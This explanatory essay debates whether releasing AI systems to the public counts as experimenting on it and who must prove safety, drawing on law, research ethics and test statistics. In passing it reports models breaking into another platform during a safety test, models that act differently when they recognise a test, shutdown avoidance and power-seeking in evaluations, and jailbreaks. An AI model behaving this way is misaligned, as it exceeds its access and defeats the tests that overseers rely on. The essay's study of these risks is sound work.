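# Whether Public Release of AI Systems Counts as Testing, and Who Must Prove Safety

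## What is in dispute: release, testing and the burden of proof

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and software and carry out tasks on a computer. They release these systems to the public, meaning anyone who signs up, pays or downloads them, while still learning what the systems can do. Critics say this amounts to testing the systems on the public. Developers reply that they test before release and that some faults show only in real use.

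A second dispute, over the burden of proof, underlies this one. One view is that a developer must show that a system is safe before releasing it, and the opposite view is that the developer may release it unless a regulator shows that it is dangerous.

The two disputes are linked, but an answer to one does not settle the other. People who run tests on others usually owe them some care in advance, so if a release is a test in the sense that matters to research ethics, someone should be responsible for its safety before it begins. Also, if some faults appear only in public use, no developer can prove before release that a system is free of them, and no regulator can prove that they exist. The decision then depends on what the rules require when neither side can prove its case. However, a duty to prove safety can exist without an experiment. Aircraft makers must show that a design is safe before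 passengers board, though few people would call a scheduled flight an experiment.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They collect and clean a very large body of data, then train the model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model in post-training, partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, so testing starts well before the product is finished. Finally, they combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. GPT-5, for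 example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such components.

Two further steps usually come before release. In pre-deployment evaluation, the developer tests the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, either alone or with external evaluators (government institutes or independent bodies). In internal deployment, the developer uses the model in its own work, for instance to write code.

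OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a staged release, the developer gives access to successively larger groups, or to successively stronger versions, and makes a decision between stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, the company introduced "blocking" evaluations of alignment (roughly, whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions and limits) that Astra models had to pass before internal use. OpenAI then restricted their use for a period before making them widely available to its staff as coding agents. Monitoring software tracked what the models did with other programs and alerted people who could stop the work. OpenAI later set up similar monitoring for outside customers. The release began with a limited group of businesses, which could use the time to repair weaknesses in their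 own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

Developers can release a model through an interface or as open weights. With an interface, the model stays on the company's computers, and users send it requests through a website or their own software. The company can monitor use, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training). The developer cannot recall those copies, users can remove safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors much of the use.

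An AI model can harm people outside the company before it is released. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model in internal use might sabotage research or copy its own parameters out of the company's computers. METR argued that developers who work in secret impose such risks "without the public's knowledge or consent". The warning gained some weight in July 2026 when, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

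### What "testing" can mean

Part of the quarrel over testing on the public comes from the word itself, which covers at least three activities.

One is finding faults that nobody has yet described. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and escape notice during development and after deployment. Developers look for such faults by attacking their own models, which is called red-teaming. *The perilous state of frontier AI* objects that the most capable systems face deliberate inputs from real attackers only once they are live. That overstates a little how new such inputs are to a live system, since OpenAI's own staff and outside testers attacked Astra before its release. But testers can only try the methods they think of, and the public is larger and more inventive.

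Another activity is measuring a known risk, where the developer knows what the fault looks like and wants to know how often it occurs. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Laboratories can measure common faults reasonably well but struggle with rare ones. *The perilous state of frontier AI* describes a pre-release check that missed any behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handled 100 million messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur 500 times daily.

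The last is learning how a system affects society. Tens of millions of people now use "AI companion" apps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small share show increased loneliness and less contact with other people. It also finds early signs of weaker demand for junior workers in some occupations that AI affects, such as writing. A laboratory cannot reproduce these effects, because they depend on how many people use a system and how those people adapt their lives to it.

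A public release can yield evidence of all three sorts. Whether that makes it a test depends partly on its form. The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the European Union AI Act's category of "testing in real-world conditions", which is temporary and aims to gather reliable data. The Act also defines participants' informed consent and a testing plan that fixes the purpose, method, place, population and period. A trial that meets the Act's conditions does not count as putting the system on the market. An ordinary public release is not a test in the Act's terms, because it has no end date or chosen sample, and users who accept the terms of service have not agreed to join a study.

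Developers nonetheless learn from public release, and do so deliberately. OpenAI evaluated Astra on difficult conversations modelled on examples from its live services, so public use of earlier models supplied material for testing a later one. The AI Act calls the systematic collection of such experience "post-market monitoring". The critics are therefore wrong that release legally counts as testing, but their charge is more persuasive as a description of how companies gather evidence.

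The line between test and release also decides which duties apply. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, similarly defines "deploy" to exclude access that a developer gives a third party mainly for developing or evaluating the model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Such definitions can have odd results. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the US government shut down dangerous systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing", and that the breach had begun inside such a test,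 with a model that OpenAI had not released.

### The parts of a burden of proof

People often speak of the burden of proof as if it were a single weight that rests on one side or the other. It has three parts, and a law can set each of them separately:

- **The producer of evidence:** who must do the tests, or pay for them, and hand over the results.
- **The standard:** how strong the evidence must be, and about how grave a harm.
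- **The default:** what happens to the release when the evidence is inconclusive.

Under proposals that US senators discussed in September 2026, a developer could have to supply evidence of its precautions and still be free to release a model unless the government acted. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be allowed to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters reporters could not establish what standard would define "reasonable". CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that the government might also gain the power to block unsafe models, and that companies could challenge a block in federal court.

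The safety standard matters as much as who must meet it. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. A model might do a lot of harm and still fall well below those thresholds.

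### One model under four rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model, Heron, and wants to know whether it would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the evaluators choose a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. They recruit 80 untrained volunteers, of whom 40 use Heron and 40 use an ordinary search engine. Nine people in the Heron group succeed, compared with six in the search engine group.

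The gap is 7.5 percentage points, but chance could easily produce a gap that size in groups this small. The usual calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 such trials) from roughly minus 10 to plus 25 points. Heron may make no difference, or it may raise a novice's chance of success from 15 per cent to 40, so the evaluation neither shows a serious danger nor rules one out.

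Real developers have faced the same uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop such weapons, and that they released the models with additional safeguards.

| Rule | Who produces the evidence | Standard | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | Nobody | None | Release |
| Report first | Developer | A truthful published report | Release once the report is out |
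| Proof of danger | Regulator | Convincing evidence of serious danger | Release |
| Proof of safety | Developer | Convincing evidence of acceptable safety | No release |

Under free release, the developer can set the result aside and start selling Heron the same afternoon. It may choose to add filters or to wait, but nobody can require either. Anyone who is later harmed can go to court.

Under report first, the developer must tell the public what it tested and what it found. An honest report would describe the trial as inconclusive and give the upper figure of 25 points. Journalists, customers and researchers could then press the company, which may or may not listen. SB 53 works broadly like this for models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the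 results, before or at release. The law forbids materially false statements about those risks but does not set a standard the results must meet.

Under a rule that requires proof of danger, three extra successes among 40 people will not persuade anyone to stop a product. A regulator that wanted better evidence would need access to Heron and the means to run a larger trial, and the release would go ahead in the meantime. Anthropic's draft bill resembles this rule, though it brings in outside evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic пропонує блокувати моделі ШІ за ризику загибелі понад 50 людей*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that evaluators who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to ask a judge to stop the release, because the draft bars federal agencies from doing so themselves. Heron's evaluators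 have found no such risk, so they would have nothing to report.

Under proof of safety, Heron stays off the market on the same figures, because the developer has not ruled out the 25-point rise. The developer could strengthen the safeguards and test again, perhaps as part of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use). It could also pay for a bigger trial, but that might go badly. With 1,000 people in each group and the original success rates, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 11 points, and the developer would have shown that Heron does help. In December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before the US Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, comes closest to this rule because it would require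 approval before any release of an advanced model.

However, the outcomes depend on what counts as proof under each rule. If "proof of safety" required only reasonable precautions, the developer might satisfy it with the trial and good filters. If "proof of danger" required only a plausible threat, the regulator could stop Heron based on the upper figure.

The form of release also matters. Suppose the regulator completes its own large trial two months after release and finds a serious danger. The company can withdraw Heron if it runs behind an interface, but if it is an open-weight model, other people already have copies, and the default that allowed its release is in effect final. A rule about release also does not cover the developer's own use of Heron during the trials. SB 53 addresses that use separately by requiring large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment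 they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### The main positions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the L.A. Times that governments can pause deployment until there is a decent level of certainty that a system will not cause harm. Many developers favour iterative deployment, which means releasing systems early and often to learn from their use. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delay can also do harm, particularly if it helps to concentrate power. Anderljung and colleagues would use risk assessments to determine whether and how a developer deploys a model, with licences as one possible way to enforce this. Anthropic's bill combines mandatory testing and disclosure with a power to block releases in the most serious cases. DT Next's editorial board would rely more on lawsuits after harm has occurred, though it concedes in *Product liability* that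 liability is an incomplete answer. METR would start earlier than any of them, with strong security measures long before a powerful model reaches the public.

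## Ethical theory: when a release is an experiment on the public

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation in their 1983 textbook, *Ethics in Engineering*. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made a similar case in their 1994 article *Society as a Laboratory*, which is mainly about risks that nobody can predict before a technology is in use. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel worked out when such an experiment would be acceptable in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015).

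Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. By this definition, Google Glass was experimental, but a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in some respects and not others. The world has more than fifty years' experience of running nuclear power stations, but very little of storing their waste, which may have to be stored for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, companies know a good deal about how chatbots draft letters, but much less about how years of daily companionship with one affects a person.

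Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know its social effects. By the time they know the effects, too many people depend on it to change it easily. Most remedies aim at better prediction, but van de Poel prefers to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust, an approach he traces partly to the philosopher Karl Popper. This sounds much like iterative deployment, although his conditions are stricter than most developers' practice.

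In March 2023 the word "experiment" reached a much wider audience through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no pause followed. The experiments in the title were training runs. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Joost Mollen, 2025) describes a broader complaint, that laboratories were racing to develop and release systems whose effects nobody could know or control. The signatories also wanted safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This would place the burden of proof on developers and hold them to the standard that protects the accused in a criminal trial.

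### From individual consent to sixteen conditions

Medical researchers normally ask each subject for informed consent, and Martin and Schinzinger wanted something similar for engineering. Van de Poel doubts that this can work. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology might affect, and even if they could, each person could veto it, however much it would benefit everyone else. The information people need to give informed consent may also not exist. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group with similar interests could consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous would be too strict, and that a majority vote would hardly count as informed consent.

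He therefore went back to the principles behind consent and took four from medical ethics: non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do some good), respect for autonomy, and justice. He then sorted the articles of three codes on human experiments (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule) under these principles and adapted them to technology, producing sixteen conditions. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work. A general chatbot is a harder case because it has no fixed purpose. Suppose a company wants to offer one to anyone who signs up and run it on its own computers.

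Seven conditions concern non-maleficence. One is that the company must exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests, before release. The company can fairly argue that no laboratory could have shown how prolonged use affects loneliness, but it can't make that argument about a common fault that two more weeks of testing would have caught.

The company must also monitor the risks while protecting privacy. People confide their illnesses and debts to chatbots, so closer monitoring means less privacy. The company's records end when the conversation does, so it may never learn that someone followed bad medical advice.

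The company must also be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. It can switch off a chatbot it runs itself, though it will be less willing once its income depends on the product. Mollen doubts that developers can adapt a language model as easily as a carmaker can redesign a car. He probably overstates the difficulty, since developers do retrain models and add filters, but they can seldom be sure that a fix works in every conversation.

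The company must contain the risks as far as it reasonably can, which is difficult with a product that people can use for almost anything. It must also scale up deliberately, for example through a staged release rather than a worldwide launch on one day. It must keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in, where people come to rely on one technology and cannot easily switch. Schools and offices risk lock-in when they rebuild their work around a single chatbot.

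The last of the seven is to avoid undermining resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with surprises. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor points to lawyers who file AI-drafted briefs with invented citations, and argues that generative AI weakens the public's grasp of shared facts. If she is right, people will also find it harder to notice other problems.

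Two of the conditions come from beneficence. First, the company must have reason to expect some social benefit. Van de Poel deliberately makes this condition easy to meet, and a useful chatbot easily meets it. Medical codes require weighing benefits against risks, but nobody can do that when many of the effects are unknown. Second, people must clearly divide responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. With a chatbot this division is often unclear, because the developer, the firm that builds an app on the model and the employer that installs the app can each say the others are responsible.

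The Declaration of Helsinki also requires researchers to publish their results, but van de Poel's list does not, so a company could satisfy his conditions and keep most of what it learned to itself. This gap seems important given Mollen's concern that AI research has moved into private companies, which choose what to study and may not share what they find.

Four conditions protect autonomy and together replace individual consent. First, the company must inform people. It can warn users on the sign-up page that the chatbot makes mistakes, but it cannot list risks that nobody has found. Second, a democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment. No such body approved ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in November 2022, although a general law such as the EU's AI Act might count as indirect approval. Third, people must be able to influence the experiment. A thumbs-down button gives users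 a little influence over later models but none over whether a release goes ahead. Fourth, people must be able to withdraw. A customer can close an account, but an employee whose manager has adopted the chatbot may have no real choice.

The remaining three conditions concern justice. The company must exclude vulnerable people from the experiment, give them extra protection, or ensure that they particularly benefit, but it may not know which of its users are children or in distress. Hazards and benefits must be distributed fairly, which is doubtful if subscribers save time while junior writers lose work. Robaey and Simons (2015), in *Responsible Management of Social Experiments*, compared existing policies on new technology with six values and found justice lacking. Last, harm must be reversible or, failing that, someone must compensate the people harmed, which a company cannot do if it cannot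 identify them.

Van de Poel allows strong moral reasons to override any of his conditions, and does not intend them as a checklist. A careful company could do well on testing, monitoring and scaling up, but it could not supply democratic approval by itself and would struggle with fairness and compensation. An open-weight release meets the conditions less well because nobody can monitor or stop all the copies.

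The framework takes a middle position on the burden of proof. It requires someone to gather evidence before release and a public body to give approval. But van de Poel does not demand proof of safety, because he thinks nobody can have it for an unfamiliar technology.

### Deliberate research in real conditions

Mollen focuses on research that people deliberately carry out in the setting where a system will be used, and sets aside the broader claim that all new technology is a social experiment. For example, New York City's public schools tried language models for lesson planning, and the US Department of Defense compared five models to see whether they could speed up access to internal information. Such research need not have a control group or a hypothesis, but the people running it must intend to learn something from it.

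Mollen argues that laboratory tests cannot replace real use, because benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) leave out the people and organisations around a system. Real use can show whether a model helps with an actual job, which of two models suits an office better, what rules the staff need and what social effects emerge. Some of this knowledge goes out of date quickly. In a 2023 trial with 112 Harvard students, phishing emails (fraudulent messages designed to trick the reader) worked far better when people wrote them than when AI did, but that result is a poor guide to current models.

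This only partly supports the developers' defence. Most of Mollen's examples are limited trials in a school system, a ministry or a university, and he adopts van de Poel's point that small trials keep the damage small. So developers need to see a system in some real use, but it does not follow that they need to release it to everybody. The exception is an effect that appears only at scale, such as a change in demand for junior workers.

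A public release can also include deliberate research. Mollen's doctoral dissertation, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), covers A/B tests, in which online platforms show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. A company that does this with a chatbot is doing research on its users, whether or not the release as a whole counts as an experiment.

### Whether the label matters

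The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks that calling a technology an experiment settles nothing. In *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), van de Poel restated the objection as a claim that the label merely replaces the old question of whether the technology is ethically acceptable. In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), Peterson later criticised three possible motives for using the label. His objection has force because many experiments are harmless, while established products such as cigarettes still kill people.

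The best reply to Peterson is that calling a release an experiment changes when people ask whether it is acceptable. According to a research project description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, supporters and opponents of a new technology both treat its introduction as a one-off decision and argue only about the grounds. If a release is an experiment, initial approval is not enough, and someone has to keep monitoring it and be ready to stop it. This advice is useful, but a regulator could follow it without calling the release an experiment, so Peterson seems right about the label, even if van de Poel's conditions are worth keeping.

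Some critics also object that people have stretched "experiment" until it has no analytical value, and Mollen lists Sven Ove Hansson among them. An ordinary product launch does not meet the strict definition in Hansson's *Experiments* (2015), which requires someone to intervene in the thing they are studying, in a way that makes at least part of the outcome predictable, so that others can repeat the result.

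Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, adds that an experimenter normally controls the experiment from outside, but nobody stands outside a technology that depends on laws, institutions and the behaviour of its users. Kroes also points out that if people redesign the technology during the experiment, they can no longer be sure what they have learned or what it applies to. This is a serious problem for chatbots, because a developer may replace the underlying model several times a year.

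One answer is that control can come after release. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a journal issue on experiments and technology, reports Viola Schiaffonati's distinction between control by anticipation and control after a product has entered society. A developer has considerable control after release over a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but very little over a model whose weights it has published.

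Kroes concludes that people should be cautious about transferring rules such as informed consent from science to technology. This is a fair point about method, but subjects need protection because someone else exposes them to risks they may not understand, and an experimenter's poor control over the experiment does not reduce that need.

Hansson's own example is Israel, where the transport ministry raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres per hour in 1993, and to 110 in 1995. The head of the Road Safety Authority called the change an "experiment", but it had no protocol, no principles for evaluation and no point at which officials would stop early. Doctors asked for the kind of ethical review that medical experiments receive, but officials ignored them. Road deaths rose. Defining "experiment" more loosely or more strictly would not have helped the drivers, who needed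 a protocol and a stopping point.

### Why US research rules rarely bind companies

Even an experiment in the strictest sense can fall outside the rules on research. The Common Rule, which many US federal agencies share, requires a review board to approve research on people and usually requires the subjects' informed consent. It applies mainly to research that those agencies carry out or fund, so it usually doesn't cover a company that pays for its own tests, though separate rules apply to tests of products such as drugs and medical devices. The Common Rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a company that only wants to improve its own product can argue that it is not seeking such knowledge.

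For example, in a study of emotional contagion, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds for one week in January 2012 by withholding some posts that contained positive or negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. They relied on Facebook's general data policy as consent, and nobody had asked the users about this study.

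Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its review board did not need to examine the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had access only to the results. After a public outcry, the journal printed an expression of concern. Its editor also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

The Facebook study had random assignment and a comparison group, so it was much closer to Hansson's definition than any chatbot launch. Its users still had no right to an ethics review. So even if critics persuaded everyone that a release is an experiment, that alone would not bring it under US research law. Mollen adds that uneven rules encourage evasion. A company can collect data that university researchers would have needed consent to gather, and the researchers may then be able to use it.

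### Where EU law draws the line

EU law applies regardless of who pays for the research. Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set the terms for real-world testing of certain high-risk systems, such as tools that sort job applications, outside regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which an authority supervises trials).

A company that wants to try such a tool on real applicants must send a testing plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may generally treat the test as approved. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

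Under Article 61, applicants must freely agree to the test beforehand, after the company has told them its aims, its length, any likely inconvenience and their rights. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

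These terms have much in common with van de Poel's conditions. Mollen sees value in giving governments a checkpoint, but warns that companies may treat the rules as a formality and may not know whose consent to seek.

Releasing a general chatbot to the public does not trigger Articles 60 and 61, because the Act does not count this as a test and a chatbot is not high-risk just because it is general. Its developer may instead have duties under the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models.

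### Why a small test may need consent when a large release does not

Oddly, a company that tests its hiring tool on 200 applicants must obtain consent from each of them under Article 61, but employers can use the tool on 200,000 applicants without that consent once it is on the market.

The Act can reasonably require consent for a test but not for a release. A test may take place before the developer has shown that the system meets the Act's requirements, and consent helps to make up for the missing assurance. Once the developer has shown this, consent is no longer needed for that purpose. Test subjects also take risks partly for other people's benefit, whereas customers usually buy a product for their own. It is also much easier to get signed consent from 200 people than from 200 million.

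The argument from assurance holds only if somebody has checked the system before release. The Act requires this check for hiring tools once its high-risk duties apply. A general chatbot needs no comparable approval, so it is harder to say what replaces consent. The argument about customers fails for job applicants, because the employer chose the tool.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog, contrasts the launch of the iPhone with that of a new cancer drug, which would have needed a decade of trials. A drug company needs consent for its trials and strong evidence before it can sell the drug, while a chatbot developer can often release its product to the public with neither. If small tests carry duties that large releases don't, developers have a reason to skip the tests. Lawmakers could fix this by relaxing the rules on tests or by requiring more evidence before release, but only the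 second would give the public more protection.

### Harm to people who never used the system

Consent from users cannot cover everyone whom a chatbot might harm. Van de Poel distinguishes individual risks, such as those from nanoparticles in sunscreen, from collective ones, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. A chatbot can create both. Bad medical advice mainly harms the person who asked for it, but if Heron, the hypothetical model, helped a novice make a biological weapon, most of the victims would probably never have used Heron. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in. A client may be harmed by invented citations in a brief without knowing that the lawyer used AI.

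Taylor argues that regulators can no longer assume that an experiment affects only one visible group. Mollen finds that researchers in real-world settings often cannot obtain consent or honor the right to withdraw without severely altering the research. A public authority can at least decide on behalf of people whom nobody can identify in advance, which is why democratic approval matters so much in van de Poel's framework. But a majority might accept a release that leaves a small group with most of the harm, so van de Poel combines approval with protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and compensation for irreversible harm.

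## Statistics and economic models: what a test can prove, and when waiting pays

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations with a chatbot and none of them produces the fault it is looking for. Call p the chance that the fault appears in any one conversation. The chance that a conversation is clean is then 1 − p, and if the conversations are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean run became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. That limit is the value of p that solves:

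(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no such complication can rule out only complication rates above about 3 per cent.

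The chatbot's limit is 3 in 10,000. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each held one conversation a week, a fault at that rate would occur 360,000 times a week. The true number might also be zero, and the developer could not rule out either possibility from this test.

A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1 per cent chance (1 − 0.999999^10,000) of appearing in the 10,000 trials. The developer would almost certainly miss it, and after release the public would encounter it about 1,200 times a week. The developer would need about 3 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

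These figures partly support the developers' defence, because a public release produces more conversations in an hour than most test programmes do in total. But a company can automate 3 million test conversations, so it can find a fault of this kind before release, though doing so is expensive.

People often mistake the upper limit for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. For example, suppose the company's old chatbot has a known fault rate of 2 in 10,000. The new one's limit is 3 in 10,000, so a manager who compares the two numbers would keep the old chatbot. Yet if every fault rate seemed equally likely before the test, the average estimate for the new chatbot is only about 1 in 10,000, and there is an 86 per cent chance that it has the lower fault rate. The paper recommends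 using all existing knowledge about the risk, such as how similar products have performed, and working with the full range of uncertainty.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from RAND, a US research organisation. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

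That assumes a perfect record, and real cars will have fatal crashes. If driverless cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a company would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer, it would need 215 billion. Common events are much easier to measure. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

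Kalra and Paddock distinguish two mistakes. Testers might conclude that a car is safer than human drivers when it isn't, or fail to show that it is safer when it is. Requiring proof of safety guards against the first mistake but makes the second very likely when evidence is scarce. If each test covered 5 billion miles, half of the tests would fail a car that would save lives.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticised RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for basing their mileage estimates on the bell curve, which fits small numbers of crashes poorly. The criticism is fair for short tests, but it does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated differently. It probably matters little at 5 billion miles, because even the safer cars would have had about 43 fatal accidents by then.

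Companies have since gathered much of the missing evidence by carrying passengers. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo could show this with fewer miles than RAND's figure because serious injuries are more common than deaths, and because a 94 per cent difference takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20 per cent one. These are the company's own figures, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study from a research institute that US insurers fund, also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

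So public use proved something that a test track could not. However, Waymo argues in a safety case that a new version is safe enough before releasing it. It later uses crash data to check whether that process works, not as the reason for release. Kalra and Paddock also wanted simulations and pilot studies before widespread use, along with regulations that officials would review on a schedule and change as evidence came in.

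### Why chatbots are harder to test than cars

The rule of three assumes that the test conversations resemble the public's, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the system stays the same. Chatbots often do not meet these conditions. Self-driving cars roughly do, though even Waymo combines miles from successive software versions to have enough data.

Some users attack the system. If 1 per cent of the 1.2 billion weekly conversations were attacks, there would be 12 million attacks a week, and 10,000 ordinary test conversations would reveal nothing about how the chatbot handles them. Once someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), thousands of people may copy it, so a fault can go from rare to common in a day without any change to the model.

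Ordinary use changes too. People who began by asking a chatbot to draft letters may later let it run software or manage their money, and a clean record on letters is little evidence that it will do those tasks safely. The developer may also replace the model, and then, strictly speaking, the count of clean trials restarts at zero.

Models can also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will make the developer more confident without making the model safer.

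Finally, testing reveals a failure only if someone notices it. A fatal crash is hard to miss, but a grader may not spot subtly wrong medical advice. If graders catch only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 conversations with no detected failures doubles to 6 in 10,000.

### Forecasting faults that have not yet appeared

A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each answer came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

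A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by repeating the request many times or, with less computation, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A request that has never produced a harmful answer can therefore still be rated riskier than another.

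The next step is to measure how the risk of the riskiest requests grows with the size of the sample. In a made-up example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. Jones and colleagues found that this proportional fall tends to continue. If it does, the riskiest of 10,000 requests would have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest scores in the test, using a standard result from the statistics of extreme events.

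They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model generated up to 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used a small sample to forecast the worst request in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72 per cent across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method that modelled the average request instead of the extremes were too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would encourage a developer to release a system.

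The method also worked on models' own behaviour, such as choosing to gain power or avoid being switched off. Here the researchers varied the instructions that set up a model for a particular job and measured its answers to multiple-choice questions. They concede that these answers might not match what the model does in open-ended work.

Their results also show why a low risk per request can be misleading. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63 per cent. An attacker who sends enough requests can therefore get a dangerous answer without a good jailbreak.

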